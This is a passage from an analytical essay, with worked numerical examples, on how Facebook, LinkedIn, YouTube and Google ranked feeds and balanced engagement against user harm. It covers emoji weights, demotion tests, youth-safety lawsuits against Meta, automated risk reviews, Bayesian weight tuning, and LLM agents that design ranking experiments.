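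He also objected that engineers would have a reason to undo the fix, because he believed launch tests still counted downstream engagement in full. Suppose post A has 4 upstream and 6 downstream points, while post B has 7 and 1. With $\gamma_2 = 1$, A wins by 10 to 8. With $\gamma_2 = 0.2$, B wins by 7.2 to 5.2. But if a launch test still scores the posts at 10 and 8, any engineer who finds a new signal that happens to favour posts like A can report a gain and launch the change. Engineers could undo the fix this way without intending to, just by keeping the changes that tested well.

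In August 2021, nearly a year and a half after the meeting with Zuckerberg, Facebook announced that it was expanding tests that put less emphasis on predicted comments and shares, but still only for political content.

### The angry reaction

Unusually, journalists could trace each decision about the weight of the angry emoji. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reports that in 2017 Facebook made every reaction emoji worth five likes, partly to reverse the decline in posting. A staff member warned that favouring controversial posts might let in more spam, abuse and clickbait. A colleague replied, "It's possible," and the weight stayed at five.

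The table gives the points for two invented posts, each with 100 likes and 200 reactions:

| Date | Angry weight | Love weight | Post with 200 angry reactions | Post with 200 love reactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 | 5 | 1,100 | 1,100 |
| 2018 | 4 | 4 | 900 | 900 |
| 2020, first cut | 1.5 | 1.5 | 400 | 400 |
| September 2020 | 0 | 2 | 100 | 500 |

For three years, the formula gave angry and love reactions the same value. In 2019, data scientists confirmed that angry reactions were much more frequent on posts with misinformation, toxicity or low-quality news. That July, staff proposed cutting the value of several reactions to that of a like or to nothing. Somebody stopped the worldwide expansion of the change at the last minute, and an employee later wrote that "the voice of caution" had won by not distinguishing between emotions. The idea was raised again later that year and failed.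 In favor of caution, staff pointed out that anger is a core human emotion and that protest movements against corrupt governments may depend on it.

Apparently, research on the people who wrote the posts finally changed the outcome. They consistently disliked getting angry reactions, whether from friends or strangers. Facebook cut the weight of all reactions to 1.5 likes and, in September 2020, cut the weight of anger to zero. According to an internal document, users then saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and their activity was unaffected.

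The volume of clicks helps explain why the last step, removing the points for "angry", caused so little loss. In 2020 people clicked "angry" 429 million times a week, "love" 11 billion times and "like" 63 billion times. At 1.5 points per reaction, "angry" supplied about 0.6 billion of the 80 billion points from these three sources, or 0.8%. Removing those points could greatly change the score of a post that drew many angry reactions while barely changing the total. "Unaffected" may still hide a small loss, because the article doesn't give the test's margin of error. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objected to the Post's framing and described engineers working out how to weight an unfamiliar signal. That account fits 2017 fairly well, but not the second half of 2019, when Facebook had the evidence and left the weight unchanged.

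Facebook had tried another approach in April 2019, when it began demoting posts with a disproportionate share of angry reactions. The documents don't show what effect this had, but demotions in general were too weak for the highest-scoring posts. A strong demotion cut a post's score in half, and a data scientist discovered that year that scores had no upper limit. The average post scored a few hundred points, but a few posts reached a billion. A post with a billion points would have to be halved about 22 times to fall to 300, so some of the most viral posts stayed at the top of the feed even after Facebook had identified them as bad.

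### Posts that were "bad for the world"

In 2020, Facebook asked users whether particular posts were good or bad for the world. This was better than asking whether they enjoyed a post, since people can enjoy posts they think are harmful. Posts that reached many people were more likely to get a "bad" rating. The team trained a model to predict which posts users would rate "bad" and demoted those posts.

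*Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) describes two tests of demoting objectionable posts. The first test made these posts less visible, but people opened Facebook less often. An internal summary read, "The results were good except that it led to a decrease in sessions". In the second test, Facebook demoted a larger set of posts less strongly. More of the objectionable content stayed in the feed, but sessions and time spent didn't fall, and Facebook approved this version.

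The article gives no figure for the lost sessions or for the extra bad content in the approved version, so outsiders can't judge whether the trade-off was sensible. Losing 3% of visits to avoid a handful of unpleasant posts would be a poor trade-off for almost any company, but losing 0.05% to avoid a tenth of all unpleasant posts would be worthwhile, at least for users. The lost sessions are also hard to interpret, because some people may have missed useful posts while others may have stopped coming back to check on an argument.

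Facebook spokesman Joe Osborne replied that no News Feed change "is ever solely made because of its impact on time spent", and that the people who talked to the Times had no decision-making authority. His statement does not rule out time spent, or sessions, as the deciding factor among several.

The Times also reported that policy staff had limited a tool for demoting posts that provoke hateful comments, after finding that it would mainly affect right-wing publishers. Rosen disputed this, saying that applying the tool to publishers' pages could punish them for their followers' comments, and that opponents could flood a page with abuse to reduce its reach. The second problem is real, and a test on a small group of users would miss it because nobody would yet have a reason to exploit the tool.

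### What each side had to prove

These decisions suggest that Facebook required evidence that a fix wouldn't hurt engagement, but no comparable evidence that an engagement change wouldn't hurt users. The difference is clearest in how executives treated unmeasured harms. Concern about a hypothetical troop of Girl Scouts helped reduce Sparing Sharing by 80%, while a staff member's warning about clickbait and abuse didn't reduce the emoji weights. Merrill and Oremus also found that Facebook gave very high weights to features it wanted people to adopt. Live video could count for up to 600 times as much as other posts, which according to one document helped some low-quality videos go viral extremely fast.

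Engagement changes did have to pass tests. KVIA carries a Facebook spokeswoman's statement that tests like those before the MSI launch are standard practice for any ranking change. But a standard test is much better at detecting lost visits than at detecting rare harms. With a million users in each group, take one metric that applies to half of all users, such as opening the app on a given day, and another that applies to one user in a thousand, such as seeing a post that incites violence. By the method in section 1, the smallest changes the test can reliably detect are

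$$\frac{2.8\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5}\,\sqrt{2/10^6}}{0.5} \approx 0.4\% \qquad \frac{2.8\sqrt{0.001 \times 0.999}\,\sqrt{2/10^6}}{0.001} \approx 12.5\%$$

of their usual levels. Suppose a company blocks every change with a significant bad result on either metric. It will usually catch a fix that costs 0.5% of visits, but will usually miss an engagement change that exposes 5% more people to incitement. The rule looks even-handed and still favours engagement.

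Facebook sometimes accepted a drop in its metrics, or the risk of one. Zuckerberg expected the 2018 change to reduce time on the platform, and it did, but the company wanted more comments and posts in exchange. After the November 2020 election, he agreed to give more weight to an internal score for the quality of news publishers, without a clear idea of how this would affect time spent. The change made CNN and NPR more visible and hyperpartisan pages less visible. Employees asked to keep this "nicer news feed", but Rosen said Facebook had always meant it to be temporary. After the Capitol riot of January 2021, Facebook capped the live-video multiplier at 60. It later cut political content further than almost anyone outside the company knew, according to The Wall Street Journal, but it did not end all recommendations of political posts.

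Facebook had no absolute rule against fixes that reduced engagement. Most of those it approved came during a crisis or applied only to sensitive subjects such as politics and health, which suggests that it required less proof when the danger was already obvious. The evidence comes mainly from frustrated employees and leaked documents, and may overstate how often fixes met resistance. Journalists would be less likely to notice a fix that didn't reduce engagement and launched without argument.

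Fixes could also be temporary. The colleague quoted in the departing employee's note had seen the company roll back working safeguards for fear of how the public and policymakers would respond. Platformer's *Meta just flipped the switch that prevents misinformation from spreading* reported in 2025 that Meta, Facebook's parent company, had turned off models that limited viral hoaxes in the United States. Meta's own analyses had found that the models could reduce a hoax's reach by more than 90%, so it can't have turned them off for lack of evidence that they worked. Meta declined to comment and pointed to earlier public statements.

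### Court records on young users

Lawsuits have since revealed records about teenagers on Instagram and Facebook. *Lawsuit alleges social media giants buried their own research* (Duffy, 2025) reports that school districts, state attorneys general and individuals are suing Meta, TikTok, YouTube and Snapchat. The districts set out their case in *Plaintiffs' Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants' Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), a brief of more than 200 pages with sections on Meta's knowledge of harms and its alleged failure to take reasonable care. Their lawyers wrote it to get the case to trial, so they selected evidence that supports their side.

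According to Analytics Insight's *School Districts Accuse Meta of Suppressing Study*, school districts allege that product teams avoided testing stronger protections for teenagers because leaders put growth first, and that Meta long delayed making teenagers' accounts private. If this is true, reviewers never considered the trade-offs described above for some safety changes, because nobody had tested them. The districts also say that Meta stopped an internal study called Mercury, which linked reduced use to better mood, and blamed the results on an "existing media narrative".

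Vaishnavi Jayakumar, Instagram's former head of safety and well-being, testified that an account could commit 16 violations for prostitution and sexual solicitation before the 17th led to suspension, according to KGUN 9, a Tucson television station. She called this a very high threshold by the industry's standards, but the quoted testimony doesn't establish that Meta chose it to increase growth. The *Social Media MDL Public Nuisance Order* (2026) also describes evidence that in 2015 Meta employees discussed how to get students to use its platforms more during the school day.

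Two juries ruled against Meta in March 2026. Education Week reports that in the New Mexico case, the state's lawyer argued that Meta knew youth safety "was less important than growth and engagement", while Meta's lawyer listed its efforts to remove harmful content and warn users. The jury found that Meta wilfully broke consumer-protection law and imposed a penalty of $375 million, about 0.2% of the company's 2025 revenue, given as $201 billion in the Associated Press' *Jury Finds Meta Platforms Harm Children* (2026). In August the judge ordered Meta to pay $567 million, mostly for treatment services for young people, according to the Associated Press' *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M* (2026).

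The other verdict came in the Los Angeles trial of Meta and YouTube. CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges* reports that a non-unanimous jury found both companies negligent in designing their platforms and at fault for not warning users. It awarded $6 million, with Meta responsible for 70%, or $4.2 million. Meta said that teenage mental health "cannot be linked to a single app", and it has appealed, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026).

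Meta has settled other cases. Its settlement with the Breathitt school district in Kentucky avoided the first trial of a school district's claims, as Bloomberg Law's *Meta Sidesteps School Social Media Lawsuit* (2026) reports. It also settled with a teenager whose trial had already begun, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026). The two juries judged Meta's conduct and the design of its products as a whole, so their verdicts don't establish whether any particular launch decision was wrong. The verdicts do put a price on harm that launch tests can miss, but the amounts so far are small for a company of Meta's size.

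### Automated risk reviews

Meta has also changed who reviews new products. Allyn and Bond (2025), in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*, reported from internal documents that the company would soon automate up to 90% of its assessments of risks involving privacy, minors and harmful content. Previously, human assessors had to approve an update before it went out to billions of users. Under the new process, the product team fills in a questionnaire and in most cases gets an instant decision from an AI system, with a list of risks and requirements. The team itself then confirms that it has met the requirements. People still review some projects, such as those with new kinds of risk, but the product team decides whether to request a human review.

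Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions, still used human expertise for "novel and complex issues", and audited the automated decisions. But according to the documents, it was also considering automating decisions about youth risk, AI safety and violent or false content. An internal announcement said that Meta's office in Ireland would keep making decisions for the European Union, which has stricter rules. TechRepublic's *Meta's Automating 90% of Risk Assessments, 'Creating Higher Risks' Says Former Exec* also reports Meta's statement that it had invested over $8 billion in its privacy programme.

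Katie Harbath, who spent a decade in public policy at Facebook, thought automation could cut duplicated work if people checked it. But Zvika Krieger, Meta's former director of responsible innovation, said that most engineers aren't privacy experts, that Meta doesn't mainly judge them on privacy, and that some past self-assessments had become box-ticking exercises. The privacy group EPIC went further, arguing in *Does Meta Care About User Safety* that AI can't accurately assess risks that depend on how people and technology interact.

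If the team behind the MSI launch had filled in a questionnaire in December 2017, it could truthfully have written that the change would show people more posts from friends and fewer from publishers. An automated reviewer might well have rated that as low risk. Human reviewers didn't prevent the launch either, but staff who had seen publishers adapt to earlier ranking changes could at least have asked how publishers would respond to this one.

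Audits help only if they are large enough to find rare mistakes. Suppose Meta automates 900 decisions and nine of them are seriously wrong. If auditors check 50 at random, they have a 60% chance of missing all nine. Checking 300 would reduce that chance to about 3%, but people would then have to review a third of the decisions Meta had automated to save their time.

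## LinkedIn and Facebook: automatic tuning of ranking weights

Years before Meta automated its risk reviews, Facebook and LinkedIn began letting software choose ranking weights. Engineers pick the metrics and set limits on how far each may fall. An algorithm then tries different weights on live users and moves towards the ones that do best. The companies say this is faster than tuning by hand and finds better weights. It also means that most new rankings reach users without anyone looking at the results first.

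### Several goals and one score

The LinkedIn feed mixes posts from a member's contacts with news, adverts, course suggestions and job recommendations, and the company measures their success in different ways. Agarwal and colleagues (2018), in *Online parameter selection for web-based ranking problems*, describe three of its metrics. "Viral actions" is the share of feed sessions in which a member likes, comments on or shares something. The others are the share of all sessions in which the member is active on the feed, and the share in which the member applies for a recommended job. As on X, an item's score is a weighted sum of predicted probabilities:

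$$\text{score} = P(\text{viral action}) + x_1 P(\text{engaged session}) + x_2 P(\text{job application})$$

A viral action always counts as 1, so $x_1$ and $x_2$ set the value of the other two outcomes relative to it. With $x_1 = 0.1$ and invented probabilities:

| Item | Viral action | Engaged session | Job application | Score, $x_2=1$ | Score, $x_2=2$ | Score, $x_2=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
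| Post | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| Job advert | 0.005 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.055 | 0.095 | 0.135 |

The two items swap places when $x_2$ passes 1.875. The formula doesn't determine the right value of $x_2$, which depends on how many comments LinkedIn would give up for one job application and on how members react to a feed with more job adverts.

Developers used to spend days estimating these weights, and had to start again after every significant change to the feed. If a new model predicts a 2% chance of an application where the old one predicted 4%, $x_2$ has to double to keep the advert in the same position.

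LinkedIn tried to replace some of the live tests with a simulator that used historical data. *Autotuning for Multi-Objective Optimization on LinkedIn’s Feed Ranking*, by Varela and Li, reports that the simulator couldn't reproduce the effect of new features such as polls, or the way one good article can make a member keep interacting with the feed. Engineers therefore went back to testing weights on live users, but ran short of traffic because there were too many combinations to test. Trying ten values for each weight gives 100 combinations with two weights and a million with six.

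### Bayesian optimisation on live users

Bayesian optimisation needs far fewer tests because it uses the result at one setting to predict the results at others. It starts by giving several groups of users different weights, spread over the range engineers allow. The measured result for group $i$ is the true effect of its weights $x_i$ plus noise, $y_i = f(x_i) + \epsilon_i$.

The software then fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an estimate and a standard deviation for every setting, including untested ones. It assumes that similar weights have similar effects. After a single test, the formulas are short. Let $s$ be the amount by which the metric typically varies between settings, $\tau$ the noise in the test, and $\rho$ the assumed correlation between the tested setting and another one. If the test measured a gain of $y$, the estimate $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ for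 the other setting are

$$\mu = \rho\,\frac{s^2}{s^2+\tau^2}\,y \qquad \sigma^2 = s^2\left(1-\rho^2\,\frac{s^2}{s^2+\tau^2}\right)$$

Here is what they give when $s$ is 1%, $\tau$ is 0.5% and the test of setting A measured a gain of 1%:

| Setting | $\rho$ | Estimated gain | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (tested) | 1 | 0.80% | 0.45% |
| B (weights close to A's) | 0.9 | 0.72% | 0.59% |
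| C (very different weights) | 0.2 | 0.16% | 0.98% |

The model lowers the estimate of A's own gain from 1% to 0.8%, because some of a good result is usually luck. This partly corrects for the winner's curse described in section 1.

Next the software chooses new weights to test, collects the results, refits the model and repeats the cycle until the best setting stops moving. At LinkedIn the problem it has to solve is

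$$\max_x\; f_{\text{viral}}(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f_{\text{engaged}}(x) \ge 0.99\,b_{\text{engaged}}, \quad f_{\text{job}}(x) \ge 0.99\,b_{\text{job}}$$

where each $b$ is the metric's level under the existing weights.

Choosing the next weights involves a dilemma. Another test near A will probably give a decent result, while a test of C may waste traffic or find something much better. LinkedIn handles this with Thompson sampling. The software draws a random curve $\tilde f$ from the fitted model, meaning one that is consistent with the data so far, and picks the weights that maximise it:

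$$x_{\text{next}} = \arg\max_x \tilde f(x)$$

Repeating such draws many times gives the probability that each setting is the best, and the software assigns users to settings in those proportions. In a choice between A and C, C would win about 27% of draws, so 27% of users would get it despite its much lower estimate. As results come in, bad settings win fewer draws, and the software assigns fewer users to them.

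Facebook's method builds on expected improvement (EI), the average amount by which a setting would beat the best one so far, $f^*$, if a worse result counts as zero. For a metric that the company wants to raise, it is

$$\text{EI}(x) = \sigma\left[z\,\Phi(z)+\phi(z)\right], \qquad z=\frac{\mu-f^*}{\sigma}$$

where $\Phi$ and $\phi$ are the distribution function and density of the standard normal distribution. With $f^*$ at 0.8%, B has an expected improvement of 0.20% and C of 0.15%, so B is the better choice for the next test. The software accounts for limits on other metrics by multiplying this figure by the probability that the setting respects all of them. If that probability is 50% for B and 90% for C, the products are 0.10% and 0.14%, and C goes first.

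This calculation treats 0.8% as A's exact gain, although the true figure could easily be 0.4% or 1.2%. In live experiments the noise is often as large as the effect, so the shortcut can lead the search to crowd around a setting that was merely lucky. Letham and colleagues instead average over the possibilities, in what they call noisy expected improvement:

$$\text{NEI}(x) = \int\!\!\int \text{EI}_c(x \mid \mathbf{f}, \mathbf{c})\; p(\mathbf{f}, \mathbf{c} \mid \text{data})\; d\mathbf{f}\, d\mathbf{c}$$

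Here $\mathbf{f}$ and $\mathbf{c}$ are the true values of the main metric and the limited metrics at every tested setting, and $\text{EI}_c$ is expected improvement adjusted for the limits. In practice the software draws many plausible sets of true values, calculates the improvement for each set as if it were exact, and averages the results. On four artificial problems with a known best answer, each repeated 100 times, this version matched or beat the alternatives.

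### LinkedIn's tuning systems

To enforce its limits, LinkedIn turned the whole problem into a single score for each setting:

$$U(x) = f_{\text{viral}}(x) + \sum_i \lambda_i\,\sigma_\epsilon\big(f_i(x)-c_i\big)$$

The function $\sigma_\epsilon$ is close to 1 if metric $i$ is above its limit $c_i$ and close to 0 if it isn't. The bonus $\lambda_i$ is large enough for the limits to take priority. With two limits and a bonus of 1 for each, a setting that meets both and produces viral actions in 5% of sessions scores 2.05. A setting that produces them in 20% of sessions but breaks the limit on job applications scores 1.20. No increase in viral actions can make up for breaking the limit. But a 0.9% fall in job applications barely lowers the score, because it stays within the limit.

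Agarwal and colleagues describe a system that recalculates its estimates every hour. The software uses a member's ID to choose which of the current settings they get, so that their feed doesn't rearrange itself at every refresh. It also keeps testing some completely random weights. In one example, the search tried scattered settings for ten steps and seemed close to an answer after five more. The next random test then pointed to a different region, and by step 30 the search had settled on a peak it would otherwise have missed.

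LinkedIn compared the setting the system had found after 36 hours with the best one from seven days of hand-tuning. It reported that the system's setting gave better trade-offs between the metrics, and wrote that it had "completely eliminated the laborious manual tuning". The saving in labour is easy to believe, but the claim about quality rests on the company's own comparison, which used the same three metrics to define success for both methods.

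Varela and Li had more trouble with noise. They found that clicks per feed load could change by 12% from one day to the next, partly because professionals use LinkedIn differently on a Friday than on a Wednesday. Their first tool tested a wide range of weights for a few days and then collected more data in a narrower range, so it compared results from different days. Suppose one weight gets 100 clicks per 1,000 feed loads on Wednesday. A better weight that would have got 102 that day is tested on Friday, when clicks are 12% lower, so it gets about 90 and looks worse. An ordinary A/B test avoids this problem by running both versions at the same time, and Varela and Li dropped the second round.

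Even the goal proved too noisy to measure. They wanted to maximise contributions (likes, comments and shares) without reducing clicks, by adjusting one click weight $\alpha$. A higher click weight produces more clicks and fewer contributions, so the best permitted value is the one that keeps clicks exactly at their old level $b$. The tool could therefore ignore contributions and solve

$$\alpha^* = \arg\min_\alpha \left|\text{clicks}(\alpha)-b\right|$$

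Automatic tuning took two days with 5% of traffic, while the manual process might take five days with 10%. It works as long as contributions keep falling when the click weight rises. If a new model changed that relationship, the tool would still match clicks, but contributions, which LinkedIn wanted to maximise, could fall undetected.

LinkedIn also applied automatic tuning to ads, suggestions of people to connect with, and notifications. *Rise of the Machines* (Gupta and Ouyang, 2020) describes the notification problem as maximising sessions, with a minimum for clicks and a maximum for the number of notifications sent. Without that maximum, the obvious way to get more sessions would be to send more notifications.

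### Facebook's 34 configurations

Letham and colleagues tuned a Facebook system in which an indexer gathered content and selected candidates, and a model then ranked them. They adjusted six parameters of the indexer and left the ranking model unchanged, aiming to raise one metric while keeping another above a minimum. An indexer's settings, such as how many items to retrieve and how much to value different items, can change a feed as much as the weights in the final score can.

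The team tested 31 configurations at once, spread evenly over the six-dimensional range. The software then proposed three more, which were enough to find one that respected the limit and did better than both the existing system and every permitted configuration in the first round. A grid with only two values per parameter would have needed 64 tests. The paper scales its results to the largest effect, so outsiders can't tell how big the gain was.

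The three proposals lay close to the limit. This is expected because the two metrics mostly moved in opposite directions, so the search could usually improve one by letting the other fall closer to the limit. A company that permits a 1% fall in job applications should therefore expect to lose close to 1% whenever the metrics conflict. If it measures each round of tuning against the result of the last, ten rounds could reduce applications by almost 10%.

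### The decisions left to people

Gupta and Ouyang list removing the human from the loop as a main benefit of their system. But people still choose the metrics, the range of weights and the limits, and those choices largely determine which weights the system selects. At LinkedIn, for example, people set the limits to allow "a small drop" and had to decide what counted as small.

A written limit is an advantage over manual tuning because software checks it every time, whereas an engineer in a hurry might overlook job applications after seeing a big rise in comments. It also gives other people something specific to dispute, which Facebook's staff lacked when they set the MSI weights partly by judgement in 2017.

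A person may also make the final choice. As section 1 mentioned, Facebook teams often picked the winning configuration by hand when the choice would have lasting effects. For fully automatic use, Letham and colleagues give a rule that, for a metric to be raised, chooses the tested setting with the highest value of

$$(\mu(x)-B)\times P(\text{all limits respected})$$

where $B$ is a fixed baseline. A setting with an expected gain of 1% and a 60% chance of respecting the limits scores 0.60. One with a gain of 0.7% and a 95% chance scores 0.665 and wins.

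That seems sensible, but the rule depends only on the probability of breaking a limit, not on the size of the violation. It treats a 5% chance of losing 1.1% of job applications the same as a 5% chance of losing half of them, though a person comparing the two would readily choose the first.

LinkedIn's hourly system can revise its weights 36 times in a 36-hour run, and most revisions are too small to justify a launch review. But an engineer who tunes by hand has to look at each result before trying the next weight, and may notice that the feed has filled up with engagement bait. When tuning is automatic, someone has to deliberately arrange that inspection.

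### What an unmeasured harm does to the optimum

Automatic tuning can make an unmeasured harm worse precisely because it searches well. Let a weight $x$ raise engagement by $4x - x^2$ and cause harm of $2x$ that no metric records, both in the same units:

| Weight | Measured gain | Unmeasured harm | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.75 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 1.0 | 3.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.5 | 3.75 | 3.00 | 0.75 |
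| 1.8 | 3.96 | 3.60 | 0.36 |
| 2.0 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 0.00 |

An engineer who tries 0.5, 1 and 1.5 and then runs out of time will choose 1.5, which still does more good than harm. The optimiser will find 2, which maximises the measured gain, but at that weight the harm cancels the whole benefit. The gain curve is flat near its maximum, so lowering the weight from 2 to 1.8 would reduce the gain by only 0.04 and the harm by 0.40. But nothing in the data would lead the software to choose 1.8. A developer who weights several reward signals when training a language model faces the same problem.

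More tests only locate the wrong maximum more precisely. Somebody has to suspect the harm, find a way to measure it, and add it to the optimization as a limit or a penalty.

Letham and colleagues used the same algorithm on Facebook's servers, where this problem is much smaller. They adjusted seven settings of the compiler, which translates the site's code into machine instructions, to reduce processing time without raising peak memory use. They tested each configuration by replaying recorded traffic on isolated machines, and found a better one after trying 30 scattered configurations and 70 chosen by the algorithm. Processing time and memory cover most of what matters in a compiler setting, and changing it doesn't lead people to write angrier posts, as changing a ranking can.

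### Faithful, noisy and gameable signals

Even a perfect search needs a goal that represents what users value. Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *Choosing the Right Weights*, ask how much weight different kinds of user behaviour deserve. In their model, the "value-faithfulness" $V_j$ of behaviour $j$ is how much more often people do it with a good item than with a bad one. Predictions of the behaviour also have a variance $\Sigma_{jj}$, which is high for rare behaviours because there are few examples to learn from. The best weights for users are then proportional to

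$$w_j \propto \frac{V_j}{\Sigma_{jj}}$$

If likes reflect satisfaction three times as faithfully as clicks but are six times as hard to predict, measured by variance, a like should get half the weight of a click. This helps explain why platforms rely so heavily on clicks and views, even though they know these are poor signs of satisfaction.

The third property in the model is how easily content producers can manipulate a behaviour. Two producers compete for first place, and each can put effort into getting a reaction without improving the item, for example by writing a clickbait title. Both put in the same effort, so the ranking doesn't change. In the model, gameable signals therefore waste producers' effort but don't hurt users.

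That conclusion assumes that manipulation leaves an item's value unchanged. But the Polish party that told Facebook it had moved to more negative posts was changing what its readers got. The paper notes that the result wouldn't hold if effort improved an item, and presumably it would also fail if effort made the item worse. The paper adds that automatic methods typically don't account for such behaviour, and that people may be better at anticipating it.

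The researchers tested their formula with data on 70 million web addresses shared on Facebook. They treated a "love" reaction as the standard of value and judged other reactions by their correlation with it. They used each month's data from 2017 to set the weights for ranking the next month's links. By this definition of value, their weights produced more than either Facebook's actual reaction weights or weights based on faithfulness alone. The advantage over Facebook's weights is partly a result of the definition, because Facebook wasn't trying to maximise "love".

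The top links also included less misinformation and came from better websites, although the formula was not designed to achieve either. This evidence is more persuasive, but it comes from re-ranking old links, so it doesn't show how users or publishers would have reacted to the new weights.

### YouTube's learned ranking function

YouTube went further and replaced the formula itself. *Learned Ranking Function* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes how YouTube moved from a hand-designed formula tuned by Bayesian optimisation to a small neural network with roughly 10,000 parameters. The network learns from users' behaviour how to combine the predictions, and it mainly optimises for a measure of long-term user satisfaction.

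The network estimates how much better off a user will be after clicking on a video than after leaving the list, since somebody who leaves the page beside a video may find something good on the home page. Let $p_c$ be the chance that the user clicks on a video when looking at it, $p_a$ the chance that the user gives up on the list at that point, $R_c$ the expected future satisfaction after a click and $R_a$ the expected future satisfaction after giving up. YouTube ranks videos by

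$$\frac{p_c}{p_c+p_a}\,(R_c-R_a)$$

For a user whose $R_a$ is 10, the formula gives a score of 0.8 to a video with a ratio of 0.8 and an $R_c$ of 11, and a score of 2.0 to a video with a ratio of 0.5 and an $R_c$ of 14. The second video ranks higher because the first attracts clicks but adds little to what the user would have done anyway. If YouTube ignored that baseline and set $R_a$ to zero, the scores would be 8.8 and 7.0, and the first video would rank higher.

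YouTube ran that comparison on live users. With $R_a$ set to zero, satisfaction attributed to recommendations on the watch page rose by 0.2%, but satisfaction across YouTube fell by 0.46%. Both changes were well outside the margin of error. A team that measured only the watch page would have launched the change and reported a success. There are few published examples of losses that a narrower metric would not have shown.

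The new system's first version beat the tuned formula by 0.21%, with a 95% interval from 0.04% to 0.38%. A better model of how people read down a list added 0.66%. YouTube also automated the weights on secondary goals, because the metrics for those goals had kept drifting when engineers changed something else. The same change to the network's design moved one secondary metric by 13.15% before the weights were automated and by 1.46% afterward. People still chose the goals and used live experiments to tune settings such as the weights on constraints.

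### Language models that propose ranking changes

The earlier tuning systems adjust numbers that people have selected for tuning. In 2026 Google engineers described systems in which language models choose what to try. *AgenticRecTune* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses Google's Gemini models to tune Discover, a feed of articles and videos. One agent (a language model with a task and tools) proposes new weights and explains them, and another criticises the proposals. Others set up the A/B tests and record lessons for the next round.

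In live tests, the new weights for the main ranking stage raised two engagement metrics by 0.62% and 0.19%. The weights for a later stage raised a measure of variety by 3.43% without reducing engagement. The critic seems to help, since a single agent achieved less than half the gains in the one task where the engineers compared the two setups. The critic's published instructions cover typos, fit with the stated goals, sound explanations and variety among the proposals, but not what a proposal might do to users apart from the metrics. The paper claims that the work no longer needs human effort, but a person must still review each A/B test before it starts.

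Other developers make similar claims. *AgentX* (2026) describes a production system that designs, runs and learns from its own recommendation experiments, while engineers work with it and improve the agents. *EvoRec* (2026) promises continuous improvement "without human intervention". Results without live tests warrant caution. *Try Before You Evolve* (2026) warns that a model's training results can look excellent while its actual rankings remain poor. It proposes briefly training each candidate and scoring the rankings on a separate group of users, which worked well on three stored datasets.

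YouTube's agents have the most freedom. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes one agent that writes and trains new versions of the ranking model, and another that selects the promising ones for live tests. The agents can change the model's structure and its reward, the quantity that the model learns to maximise. One launched reward adds a signal for whether a user is actively engaging with content on the site. It raised YouTube's site-wide metric by 0.05% and the metric for the affected page by 0.17%. For another change, the agents tuned four reward settings in two weeks, after engineers had failed for months to find values that improved both metrics.

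These gains are small but typical for a mature product. On average, the agents' launches beat 64% of recent manual launches on the site-wide metric. The choice of reward is more worrying, because the paper gives YouTube's goal as long-term satisfaction, but the written objective of the agent that designs rewards is to find signals "highly predictive of user engagement". One of the agent's tests is how well the model predicts long watches. YouTube had spent years adding surveys because watch time alone was a poor guide to satisfaction.

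People supply the initial research idea and review the metrics at the end. Some guardrails are instructions in the agent's prompt, such as not to let a certain metric rise by more than 1%. The team used to run one to ten experiments a week, each taking an engineer one to ten hours. It now runs about 100 a week, with no engineering time listed. Much of the earlier engineering time was probably drudgery, but the work also gave engineers a reason to look closely at what each change did. A reviewer with five hours a week could spend an hour on each of five experiments, but only three minutes on each of 100.

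## Google ads and Facebook notifications: the sum of many approved changes

A product can get worse over a few years even if every launch passes its test and reviewers read the results correctly. Some harms are too small for one test to detect, and others take months to appear. Changes that work well alone can clash once they are all live. Companies also overestimate the gains from the changes they select, so they weigh any harm against an inflated benefit.

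### Small losses in the same direction

A loss of 0.05% is far below what the million-user test in section 1 can detect. If 500 launches each lower the same guardrail metric by that much, the share that remains is

$$0.9995^{500} \approx 0.78$$

which is a loss of about 22%. At its 2023 rate, Google makes 500 launches in five or six weeks, although most of them wouldn't affect the same metric. YouTube, with its 150 watch-time changes a year, would need more than three years.

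Undetected effects can also be gains, however. If each launch raises or lowers the metric by 0.05% at random, most of the effects cancel, and the typical total after 500 launches is only $0.05\% \times \sqrt{500}$, or about 1.1%. Small effects therefore cause serious drift only if they lean the same way. For $N$ launches with an average effect $b$ and a spread $s$ around it, the total is roughly

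$$Nb \pm s\sqrt{N}$$

The average effect accumulates faster than the random variation, so even a small average effect eventually outweighs chance. With an average of −0.01% per launch and a spread of 0.05%, the two contributions are equal in size after 25 launches. After 500, the average effect adds up to a 5% decline, while chance accounts for about 1.1%.

A shared primary metric can make launched changes harmful on average even if teams propose no more harmful changes than helpful ones. Suppose a company's ideas have an average effect of zero on user satisfaction, with a standard deviation of 0.05%, but ideas that increase viewing time tend to do slightly worse on satisfaction (a correlation of −0.3 with the measured gain in viewing time). If the company launches every idea with a measured gain in viewing time, the average launched change lowers satisfaction by 0.012%, and 500 of them lower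 it by about 6%. Teams with unrelated metrics would push satisfaction in different directions, but YouTube gave its teams shares of a single watch-time goal.

### Effects that take months to appear

Users also learn from experience. Somebody who has clicked on several useless ads may stop looking at ads altogether. A simple model of a change's effect after $t$ months is

$$E(t) = D + L\left(1-e^{-t/T}\right)$$

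where $D$ is the immediate effect, $L$ the eventual effect of what users learn, and $T$ sets how quickly they learn it. The table uses invented values, with $T$ at four months. Extra ads raise revenue by 3% at first, but users eventually learn to ignore them, which costs 5%. Fewer notifications reduce visits by 2% at first, but in time people visit 3% more because the notifications bother them less.

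| Time since the change | More ads: revenue | Fewer notifications: visits |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | +2.4% | −1.6% |
| One month | +1.9% | −1.3% |
| Four months | −0.2% | −0.1% |
| One year | −1.8% | +0.9% |

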